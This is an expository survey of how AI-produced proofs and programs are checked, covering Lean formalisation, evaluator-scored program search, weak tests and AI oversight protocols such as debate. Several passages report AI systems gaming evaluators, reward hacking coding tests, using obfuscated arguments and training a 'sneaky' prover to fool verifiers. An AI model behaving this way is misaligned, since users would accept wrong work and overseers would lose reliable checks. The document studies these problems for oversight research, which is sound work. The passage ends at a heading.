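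AlphaProof solved 33.2% of 258 earlier IMO problems when given two minutes on one TPU per problem, and 58.3% when given 500 TPU-days per problem, 360,000 times as much computing. Newer systems have done much better on other tests. AlphaProof solved at most 56.1% of a selection of problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. Logical Intelligence (2026) announced in May 2026 that its agent Aleph had solved 668 of the 672 problems in the full collection.

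Newer pipelines can also find an argument in ordinary mathematical language first and translate it afterwards, so a result can be published without the translation. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that a model found the arguments at a total computing cost of about $2,000, based on OpenAI's prices for another of its models. People then wrote them up with the model's help, and the model translated each one into Lean. OpenAI reported spending 88 hours finding its September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for the motion of fluids, and 17 hours formalising and checking it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

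### The manuscripts of October 2026

OpenAI did this on a large scale. It gave about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and, on 6 October 2026, published the results it considered significant. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that these filled 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

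Around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an article from Buzzard's project to formalise mathematics. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised fourteen more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims.

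The withdrawals are only weak evidence that the checked papers are more reliable. All three go back to a single error, and an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would have had a 55% chance of being in one without code. The way the kernel works is a better reason to trust the checked proofs. In particular, if a Lean proof relies on an earlier result that has a gap, the gap appears in the list of axioms.

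The only way to check the other manuscripts is for someone to read them, at OpenAI or elsewhere. Reading can catch errors, as it did here, but it can also miss them, and it can be very slow. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes the case of the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, twelve referees were only "99% sure" that the proof was correct. Thomas Hales, one of its authors, then started a project to check it by computer, which finished in 2014.

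An unchecked proof may well be correct. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Readers cannot yet tell which ones contain errors. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

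A paper can come with Lean code even though Lean has not checked its main result. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for example, gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some of the translations into Lean were unfinished.

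### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a complete Lean proof establishes only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended theorem. Buzzard gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for any natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet it looks right and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

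People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a translator accidentally adds the condition that *n* is both greater than 5 and less than 3. No number meets this condition, so any conclusion follows, and the kernel will correctly accept a proof that is worthless to the mathematician.

Hubert and colleagues found both kinds of error in miniF2F, a collection of school competition problems that researchers use to compare AI provers. Some of its statements were false and others had contradictory conditions, so they corrected the collection before testing AlphaProof on it.

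The kernel is a safe test for the goal "prove this formal statement" but not for the goal "answer my question". If a model writes both the statement and the proof, a false acceptance can occur without any deception. For example, if the model translates a hard problem in ten ways and one translation is wrong and easy to prove, the search will probably succeed on that one first.

The description of a result can also be stronger than the formal statement that was proved. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists. It described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize each. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical article on a Columbia University website, objects that the Lean code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem accepts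 that form only if the solver also proves further properties. Rechecking the proof with the kernel could not answer this objection, because the objection is about what was proved.

Similar mistakes can go unnoticed in definitions. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem listing the basic building blocks of all finite groups. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved it in Lean, but the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

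He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof should exist. But this reasoning does not cover a definition so broad that it includes groups that don't belong, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

### Catching a wrong statement

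Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any theorem that a machine has supposedly checked:

1. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Software can do most of the work for the last three. The first needs a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis did well on all four, according to Xataka. Mathlib already contained a one-line statement of the hypothesis, which Alpöge had not written. Dozens of people compiled the code, and comparator confirmed that it proved the Mathlib statement. Several independently written kernels also accepted the proof, one of them in 28 minutes. These kernels are unlikely to share a bug, so their agreement makes the fourth problem much less likely.

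Having the statement before the proof helped. In a Lean forum exchange (Rute and Hernández, 2025), Rute had urged the community to work out how to specify target theorems so that anyone could check whether a proof established the intended result. Fixing the statement first also prevents a model from changing it to suit the proof it has found.

Mathematicians who formalise their own papers, as Taylor does, have a different advantage, because they know what each theorem is supposed to say.

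When a model has to write the statement, other tests can catch some of the errors. AlphaProof's translator produces several versions and compares them, and AlphaProof then makes a quick attempt to prove or disprove the result. That attempt would immediately expose the flaw in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. An unexpectedly quick proof of a famous open problem would also be a reason to recheck the statement. If a trusted human translation exists, AlphaProof can try to prove that the two are equivalent, but then the user has little need for the new one.

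*Asking the Right Question* (2026), a Stanford essay on using formal methods to oversee AI, argues that a person needs to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, but not every line of the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, this means reading one line of Mathlib instead of 17 million lines of proof. The reduction is smaller for the classification of finite simple groups, where somebody still has to read thousands of lines of definitions.

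### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

Mathematicians usually want to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct, partly because its ideas may help them with other problems. The kernel checks only whether the proof is correct. Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a colleague could not understand the OpenAI manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A set theorist wrote in *Disarming the AI Bomb*, a November 2026 blog post, that most mathematicians he had spoken to were in no hurry to read the manuscripts, and that some questioned whether anyone needed to decipher them.

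AI can also help explain the proof. Within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable accounts of the proof. But the kernel checks only the code, so readers have to judge whether such an account explains the proof correctly.

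## Programs found by AI against a score

Few programs come with a proof that they are correct, so programmers usually run a program and measure something, such as how long it takes or how many test cases it passes. An AI model can write thousands of programs while a computer runs and measures each one and keeps the best. The researcher is still the user and the model is still the server, but the sensing function is now a score. For some problems the score is almost as reliable as a proof checker, but for many others a wrong program can score well.

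### How the search works

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of search with Google DeepMind's FunSearch. The system rewrote a single Python function of up to 20 lines and used millions of samples from a small language model. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

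AlphaEvolve's user supplies a working program, however crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also supplies an *evaluator*, a piece of code that runs a program and returns one or more numbers. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It draws a program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided.
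3. The model proposes a change to the first program.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program. To save time, it can start with easy tests and go on to harder ones only if the results are promising.
5. The new program and its score go into the database.

The database favours high scores but keeps some variety, so that the search doesn't get stuck improving one mediocre idea.

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems was the *kissing number*, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions nobody knows the exact value, and the largest known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593. The evaluator can check such an arrangement, regardless of which program produced it or how, by computing the distance between every pair of spheres, about 176,000 distances.

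For most problems of this kind, the evolving program is itself a search program. It receives the best arrangement so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. One slow call to the model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

### Records set and broken

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) extended the list to 67 problems and also reported the failures. AlphaEvolve usually rediscovered the best known result and sometimes improved on it.

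Other systems have since beaten many of these records:

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | 604 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 | 0.380871 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.96258 |

The 604 spheres come from EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents build on each other's solutions (*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, 2026). For the overlap problem, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues reached 0.380876 in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), and the slightly better value in the table is cited in a search log in *EvoDuet* (2026). Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets set the third record in *ImprovEvolve* (2026), after a person scaled up the evolved program.

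AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous method, from 1969, needed 49. A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) did the same without complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that needs only 204 operations besides the multiplications.

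These searches no longer require a large laboratory. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new circle-packing records for $28. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) raised the known bounds in nineteen dimensions.

A new record shows that an arrangement of that quality exists, but not that it is the best possible. The universal user for a one-shot goal stops when its test indicates success, but a search for the highest score has no test that shows it is finished, so someone has to decide when to stop it.

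Google also uses AlphaEvolve in its own operations. A rule it found for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity of Google's data centres. Another change sped up an important step in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds results from other fields, including 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. The system became generally available to customers in July 2026, according to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, since updated).

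### A better list and a better signal

The universal user also proposes programs, tests them and tries again, but it works through a list whose order ignores which programs are likely to work. A trained model gives most of its probability to programs that resemble those people write, so far more of its attempts are worth running. Its distribution over programs corresponds to the distribution *P* in Juba and Sudan's model of compatible beliefs.

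Small changes to the prompt can shift that weight considerably. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to find small sets of a certain kind in a finite geometry, and it found only mediocre ones. When they told it that sets of a particular smaller size existed, without saying how to build them, it soon found much better ones and eventually reached that size. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on a circle-packing problem. It reached the best previously reported result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, and in one of three without them.

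The blind list's one advantage is that it eventually reaches every program, whereas a model may give the right program so little probability that it never comes up in practice. This fits Georgiev and colleagues' experience that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new idea.

The score helps by distinguishing better failed attempts from worse ones. If the evaluator reported only whether an arrangement had at least 593 spheres, every attempt before the last would look equally bad. The number of spheres is more informative, but it doesn't distinguish an arrangement with almost enough room for another sphere from one with no spare room. For a problem about cylinders that all touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues got better results by scoring the distances between the cylinders than they expected from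 counting the pairs that touch. Even a finely graded score only ranks the attempts, without indicating what to change.

Researchers disagree about how much the evolutionary part of the system contributes. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of its earlier successes, results on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers got worse. But Gideoni and colleagues found that much simpler methods did about as well as ShinkaEvolve. They gave each method a budget of $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Independent samples from a model matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine. A method that also showed the model earlier programs chosen at random, regardless of score, matched or beat it on six.

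Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so their ranking is uncertain. In 11 dimensions, none of the three methods got beyond 438 spheres, far below AlphaEvolve's 593, so the simple methods may fall behind on harder problems or with larger budgets. Their clearest result came from changing how a problem was stated. On one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three methods had improved the record only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482.

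Yuksekgonul and colleagues train an open model during the search, using its own attempts at a single problem. The system runs 50 rounds of 512 attempts each, which costs about $500. Because the model is trained as the search goes on, its attempts improve, which can't happen when a search follows a fixed list.

### When the test accepts wrong answers

The evaluator for kissing numbers can check every pair of spheres. A program that sorts lists is harder to test because a test suite contains only some of the infinitely many lists, so a wrong program may pass every test.

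Suppose that a share *p* of a model's proposals is correct, and that the test accepts every correct proposal and a share *f* of the wrong ones. The user takes the first proposal that passes. The probability that it is correct is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If *p* and *f* are both 1%, out of 10,000 proposals the 100 correct ones pass, and so do 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only about half of accepted answers are therefore correct. The table shows how this share changes with a stricter or laxer test when 1% of proposals are correct.

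| Wrong proposals accepted (*f*) | Accepted answer is correct | Average number of proposals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 91 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 99 |

Making more proposals doesn't raise the figure in the middle column. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a more general formula, which also covers tests that reject some correct answers. In the example with *p* and *f* at 1%, a user that makes at most 50 proposals gets a correct answer 32% of the time. With 500 proposals this rises to 50%, and allowing more doesn't raise it further. The extra proposals make it more likely that some answer passes the test, but they don't make a passing answer more likely to be correct.

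Checking each answer several times may not help either. Repetition works for Juba and Sudan's interactive proofs because each run uses fresh coin tosses. A fixed test suite will usually give the same result every time. An AI judge's verdicts may vary, but repetition can then make some wrong answers more likely to be accepted. Suppose the judge always accepts correct answers, always rejects most wrong ones, and accepts a few wrong ones 60% of the time. If the user takes the majority of three verdicts, those few are accepted about 65% of the time.

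The tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose the model gets half the tasks right on 50% of its attempts and the other half on 0.1%, and the test accepts 1% of wrong answers. With one attempt per task, 97% of the accepted answers are correct. With unlimited attempts, every task eventually gets an accepted answer, but only 54% of those answers are correct, because the easy tasks are finished early and most answers accepted afterwards are wrong. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, one attempt per task benefits the user, but unlimited attempts are worse than making none.

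Evolutionary systems face a further risk because they keep the program with the highest score, not the first acceptable one. Suppose a flaw in the evaluator greatly inflates the score of one program in 10,000. A search through 100,000 programs will almost certainly find such a program, though a search through ten almost certainly would not, and the system will then show it to the model as an example to follow. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit gaps in evaluators, including some that checked a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere.

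### What the experiments show

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) made repeated sampling popular by showing that the share of tasks with at least one correct answer keeps growing over thousands of attempts. It also warned that unit tests, which are small automatic tests of individual functions, sometimes accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of those mistakes. They used two collections of short programming tasks that come with a basic set of tests and a much larger, hidden set. For each task they drew 50 to 1,000 solutions from each model, accepted those that passed the basic tests, and used the hidden tests to determine which were correct. Weaker models produced a larger share of solutions that passed the basic tests but failed the hidden ones. As a result, some of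 them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

When the penalty for accepting a wrong answer was four times the value of a correct one, five attempts or fewer were best for all four models in that comparison. With larger penalties, the best number could be zero. The models are old and the tasks small, so the exact numbers won't carry over to current systems, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any model whose test accepts some wrong answers.

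A more recent experiment varied the quality of the test directly. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered 512 school mathematics questions 32 times each, and a verifier chose among its answers. Some of the verifier's verdicts were deliberately reversed at random:

| How the answer was chosen | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
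| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Most common answer, no verifier | 45.5% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |
| Single answer | 20.9% |

With 30% of its verdicts reversed, the verifier did worse than a simple vote among the answers. Reversing even 10% lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points, to 53.1%. The formula would predict about 70% if all questions were equally hard. The measured figure is lower, as one would expect when some questions are so hard that most of the accepted answers to them are wrong.

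*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls this kind of loss the *generation-verification gap* and tries to reduce it by combining several weak verifiers. The combination can do better than any single verifier, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes.

### Passing the tests without meeting the specification

AI agents now write more code than developers can read, so developers often rely on tests alone. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how misleading this can be. Its 30 tasks range from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then check whether the same features work together, as the specification requires.

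Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed a large part of the hidden ones. For the coding agent Claude Code, the difference between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search method. The largest difference in any run was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Stronger models had smaller differences, though none had zero. Letting the agents search for longer did not reliably help, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

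Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference *reward hacking*, meaning that the agent optimises the test at the expense of the task. That seems too broad, because an agent that was trying to do the task but made mistakes where the parts of a large system meet would show the same difference. In both cases, though, the result for the user is a false acceptance that the visible tests don't detect.

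*EvilGenie* (2025) looks more specifically for deliberate gaming. Coding agents did this far more often on problems with ambiguous instructions than on clear ones, although only nine problems were ambiguous and 145 were clear. The rate showed no significant trend over time.

### Making a weak test stronger

Each improvement to a test has to reduce the share of wrong answers that pass. If a second test also accepts 1% of wrong answers, independently of the first, only 0.01% of wrong answers pass both. In the example above, this raises the chance that an accepted answer is correct from 50% to 99%. If both tests accept the same wrong answers, the chance stays at 50%.

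*Hidden tests* are the simplest kind of second test. In the two coding experiments, many programs that passed the visible tests failed the hidden ones. Google tested its new job-assignment rule on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used, and measurements after deployment confirmed the gain. But a hidden test loses its value if people keep using it to choose between candidates, because the search then optimises for that test too.

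A high score may also be luck. Gideoni and colleagues studied systems that search for ways to combine several calls to a model to solve competition mathematics problems. Each candidate's score came from only a few runs, so the search tended to pick lucky candidates. When they reran the winners, the scores fell, and a simple majority vote did better than any of the winners on new problems. Rerunning a winner before trusting its score is an easy precaution.

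People can also carry out *independent checks*. When AlphaEvolve sped up part of the code that runs Google's models, the evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. Such a review is practical because it covers one program rather than thousands.

Designers can also limit the mistakes a program can make. Google's rule for assigning jobs only ranks machines that another system has already found suitable, so a bad rule wastes capacity but never sends a job to a machine that can't run it. Choosing a good restriction or a good score requires knowing what could go wrong. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state.

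Since the programs are untrusted, they should run in isolation, without access to the evaluator or anything else of value. AlphaEvolve runs its candidates in such a sandbox. Isolation protects the computer and keeps a program from altering its own score, but it doesn't stop the test from accepting a wrong answer. It also doesn't prevent a program in use from causing harm that the score doesn't measure.

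The most reliable remedy is a *formal specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do, together with a proof that the program satisfies it. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that any AI method for mathematical discovery needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert who certifies the result. Georgiev and colleagues obtained a computer-checked proof in one case, while looking for small *Kakeya sets*, which contain a line in every direction, in geometries with a finite number of points. Each prime number gives a different geometry, so the evaluator could test a construction only for some primes. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked for all the primes tested, another AI system called Deep Think wrote a proof that it always works, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult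 for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians had to check it themselves.

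## Goals a weaker party cannot check alone

People who ask an AI model for help are often the weaker party, because the model can produce work they could not produce themselves and sometimes cannot check. The theorems hold for servers of any kind, including AI models, but research on overseeing AI grew out of interactive proofs and developed separately from goal-oriented communication. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), for instance, cites Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol for delegating computations but none of the papers on goal-oriented communication. Sorting the goals people give AI models by the available test, as the table does, is therefore an inference from the theorems.

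| Test available | Example | What the theorems guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The answer proves itself | Factoring a number | The user never accepts a wrong answer, whatever the server does |
| The server can prove the answer in conversation | Deciding who wins a Hex position | The user rarely accepts a wrong answer, whatever the server does |
| The result shows later, and failures are tolerable | Forecasting how much bread a bakery will sell | The user fails only finitely often if some strategy on its list works and has a viable test |
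| No safe test is known | Answering an open-ended research question well | Nothing, unless the user knows more about the server |

People and models already share a language, so the user mainly needs a safe test.

Every evening, the bakery sees how many loaves are left, so it can drop a forecasting method that wastes too much bread. But it gets no warning before a particular bad day, so the guarantee is useless if one failure would close the bakery. The bound on failures also grows with the delay before results appear, which makes the guarantee much less useful for a decision whose effects take ten years to show.

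For a one-shot goal without a safe test, no user can succeed with every server in the class, but the user can still narrow the class. For example, someone who knew that a model was honest and competent could accept its answers. They would need evidence for that, though, and a model's record on goals that people can check may not carry over to goals that they can't.

### Human judgement as a black box

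Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give the example of a model that drafts long legal contracts. Misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost governments and companies millions, so every passage has to be right, but experts can't read a whole contract each time the model needs feedback in training. An interactive proof would help if "right" had a mathematical definition, but here a contract is right if a careful human reader would conclude that it is.

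Complexity theorists represent such a reader by an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The standard proofs for PSPACE don't work with a black box. In the sum-check example, the verifier evaluated a polynomial at (37, 20), although only the values at 0 and 1 meant anything in the original question. A lawyer who marks each clause 1 for valid or 0 for invalid can't supply a value at 37.

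*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that proofs with a single prover cannot cover every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on all the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check every one.

### Debate between two models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a human decides which one won. With this change, a weak judge can again get reliable answers to every question in PSPACE, even if the questions involve an oracle. However, the original theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real model has.

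Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed that assumption with *doubly-efficient debate*. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. One model, the proponent, gives an answer and writes out every step of the reasoning behind it.
2. The other model, the critic, points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The human checks only that step.

If the answer is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and an honest critic can find it by checking each step. If every step is right, the critic has no error to find. The human makes the same small number of judgements whether the contract has ten clauses or ten thousand. The honest model needs only slightly more computing time than the reasoning itself takes, and it wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

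People's judgments differ, so a second version has the proponent predict what share of raters will agree with a judgment. Suppose the proponent is a model reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves out a study because the study's method is flawed. It has to state the probability that a human rater would see the flaw, say 75%. If the critic objects, raters look at the study, and the proponent wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

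The number of judgements in this version doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning, but it can be enormous. It depends on *K*, which measures how much the final answer changes when the raters' opinions shift slightly. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* = 1, settling one objection takes about 20 million judgements. The version that the three researchers checked in Lean has different constants. A practical debate would surely use fewer judgements, but with weaker guarantees.

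The theorems also make strong assumptions: the debating models can predict human judgements accurately, people could check the whole argument given enough time, and human judgement is correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most work on verifying AI outputs either uses the checks for training or assumes that the checker makes no mistakes.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

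Writing out every step takes a lot of work, so many versions of debate let the proponent break a claim into a few subclaims. The critic picks one, the proponent breaks that one down further, and so on until a human can judge what remains. Beth Barnes found a serious weakness in this method in 2020. A dishonest proponent can choose subclaims so that both debaters know one is false but neither can find out which.

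Suppose the proponent claims that a large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number has factors, without finding them. The proponent divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. To refute this, the critic has to name a range that contains a factor. That is easy for 1,022,117, but nobody knows a fast way for numbers with hundreds of digits. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such *obfuscated arguments* also arose without prompting in experiments.

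In their protocol, the critic, now called the *estimator*, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. The other model, the *prover*, then picks a subclaim and must say whether the estimate is too high or too low.

Suppose the prover breaks a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify the false one. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is probably wrong by only ten percentage points. The prover's reward is proportional to this error. If it hides the flaw the same way at the next level, the error falls to about one point, so obfuscation brings the prover very little reward.

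Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results about this protocol. An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have only a limited effect on the conclusion. An honest estimator can win on average against any dishonest prover, even if the prover's argument is unstable. Three of the authors found an error in the first published version of the main theorem and fixed it by changing the definition of stability.

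The estimator needs more computing power than the prover by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step. With ten subclaims, this factor includes 2^30, or about a billion, so the prover has to break each claim into very few subclaims at a time.

In goal-oriented communication terms, the protocol's test is not viable for true claims that have only unstable arguments, because it rejects them along with false ones. It is also safe only on average over many questions, whereas Goldreich and colleagues require safety whatever the world does. Average safety is enough for training a model on thousands of questions, but not for a person with one important question.

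*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) closed this gap with a simpler protocol. The proponent breaks a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The critic either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case the proponent loses, or picks a subclaim for further debate.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published studies support it, and the proponent says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 are misreported. Even a critic that knows nothing about the subject has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a misreported study by picking one of the 66 at random. If the proponent had said that only 50 studies support the claim, a single misreported one could overturn it, and the critic would object that the argument is too sensitive.

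The critic's chance of exposing a false claim shrinks with each level, but much more slowly than the number of subclaims grows. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, an argument with three levels has 970,299 subclaims at the lowest level. A critic with a one-in-four chance of success at each level exposes a false claim in one run out of 64 on average, so 293 runs are enough to expose it with 99% probability.

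The guarantee holds for each individual question, and each side does best by being honest, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on the same arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box, assuming nothing about how people judge.

### Doing without an opponent

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models, at least one of them truthful, and training that actually makes them compete, none of which is certain in practice. They therefore return to a single prover and ask when one is enough.

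One case is a *robust* computation, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers are wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample. If the result stays the same with up to 1% of the answers wrong, the number of human judgements needed is a constant times 100, regardless of how many the full computation would use. This version protects only against provers with realistic computing power, but Chen and colleagues also give versions that protect against provers with unlimited computing power and require more of the verifier.

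Requiring robustness seems reasonable when fallible people supply the answers, and a designer can often create it by asking several people the same question. But this requirement excludes contracts in which one comma matters. A random sample will probably miss the comma, while a competent critic can point to it. The choice between the two methods depends on whether it is more plausible that the task tolerates a few errors or that the second model will report them.

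Experiments on debate have given mixed results. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, cite a 2022 study in which debate did not make human judges with little time more accurate. In a later study, people judged better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who was honest only half the time. Most of these experiments used questions about a short story, and the debaters' advantage was access to the text, so the results provide less evidence about cases where the debaters are simply more capable than the judge.

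### Training models to be checkable

Developers can also train a model to justify its own answers without an opponent. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) start with a verifier that people have written and proved sound, then train a model to give an answer and convince the verifier in conversation. The model can learn by imitating successful conversations or from its own attempts that the verifier accepts.

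The verifier's soundness holds for every question and every model, but the model's rate of convincing the verifier is only an average over the questions it usually receives. If the model convinces the verifier on 96% of them and the verifier accepts a wrong answer at most 1% of the time, at least 95% of the model's answers are correct. More usefully, a person with one question can use the verifier to check that answer instead of relying on the average.

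As a demonstration, Amit and colleagues trained a model to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the answer. The proofs are short. For 42 and 30 the answer is 6, because 6 divides both and 6 = 3 × 30 − 2 × 42. Any number that divides both 42 and 30 also divides 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, so it can't be larger than 6. These answers are far easier to check than a contract, and the method works only for goals that already have a sound verifier.

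Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI also trained the verifier. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and repeated two steps. They first trained a small model, the verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. Then they trained a larger model in two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky". Both roles earned rewards for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one.

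Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only a small model as the judge. A model trained only for correct answers solved more problems, but people found its solutions harder to check. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by training for checkable solutions a *legibility tax*.

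Training made honest solutions easier to confirm, but it also made the model better at deceiving people, who got worse at judging its sneaky solutions. A user who doesn't know which role the model is playing therefore cannot count on its solution being easier to check. The evidence for the verifier is also only experimental, since Kirchner and colleagues tested it against a limited set of attacks by models from the same family. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) takes a similar approach, with verifiers that learn instead of following rules that people wrote.

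The training also needs known answers to some of the problems, but for many goals that people can't check, nobody has such answers. Kirchner and colleagues left training without known answers for later work.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

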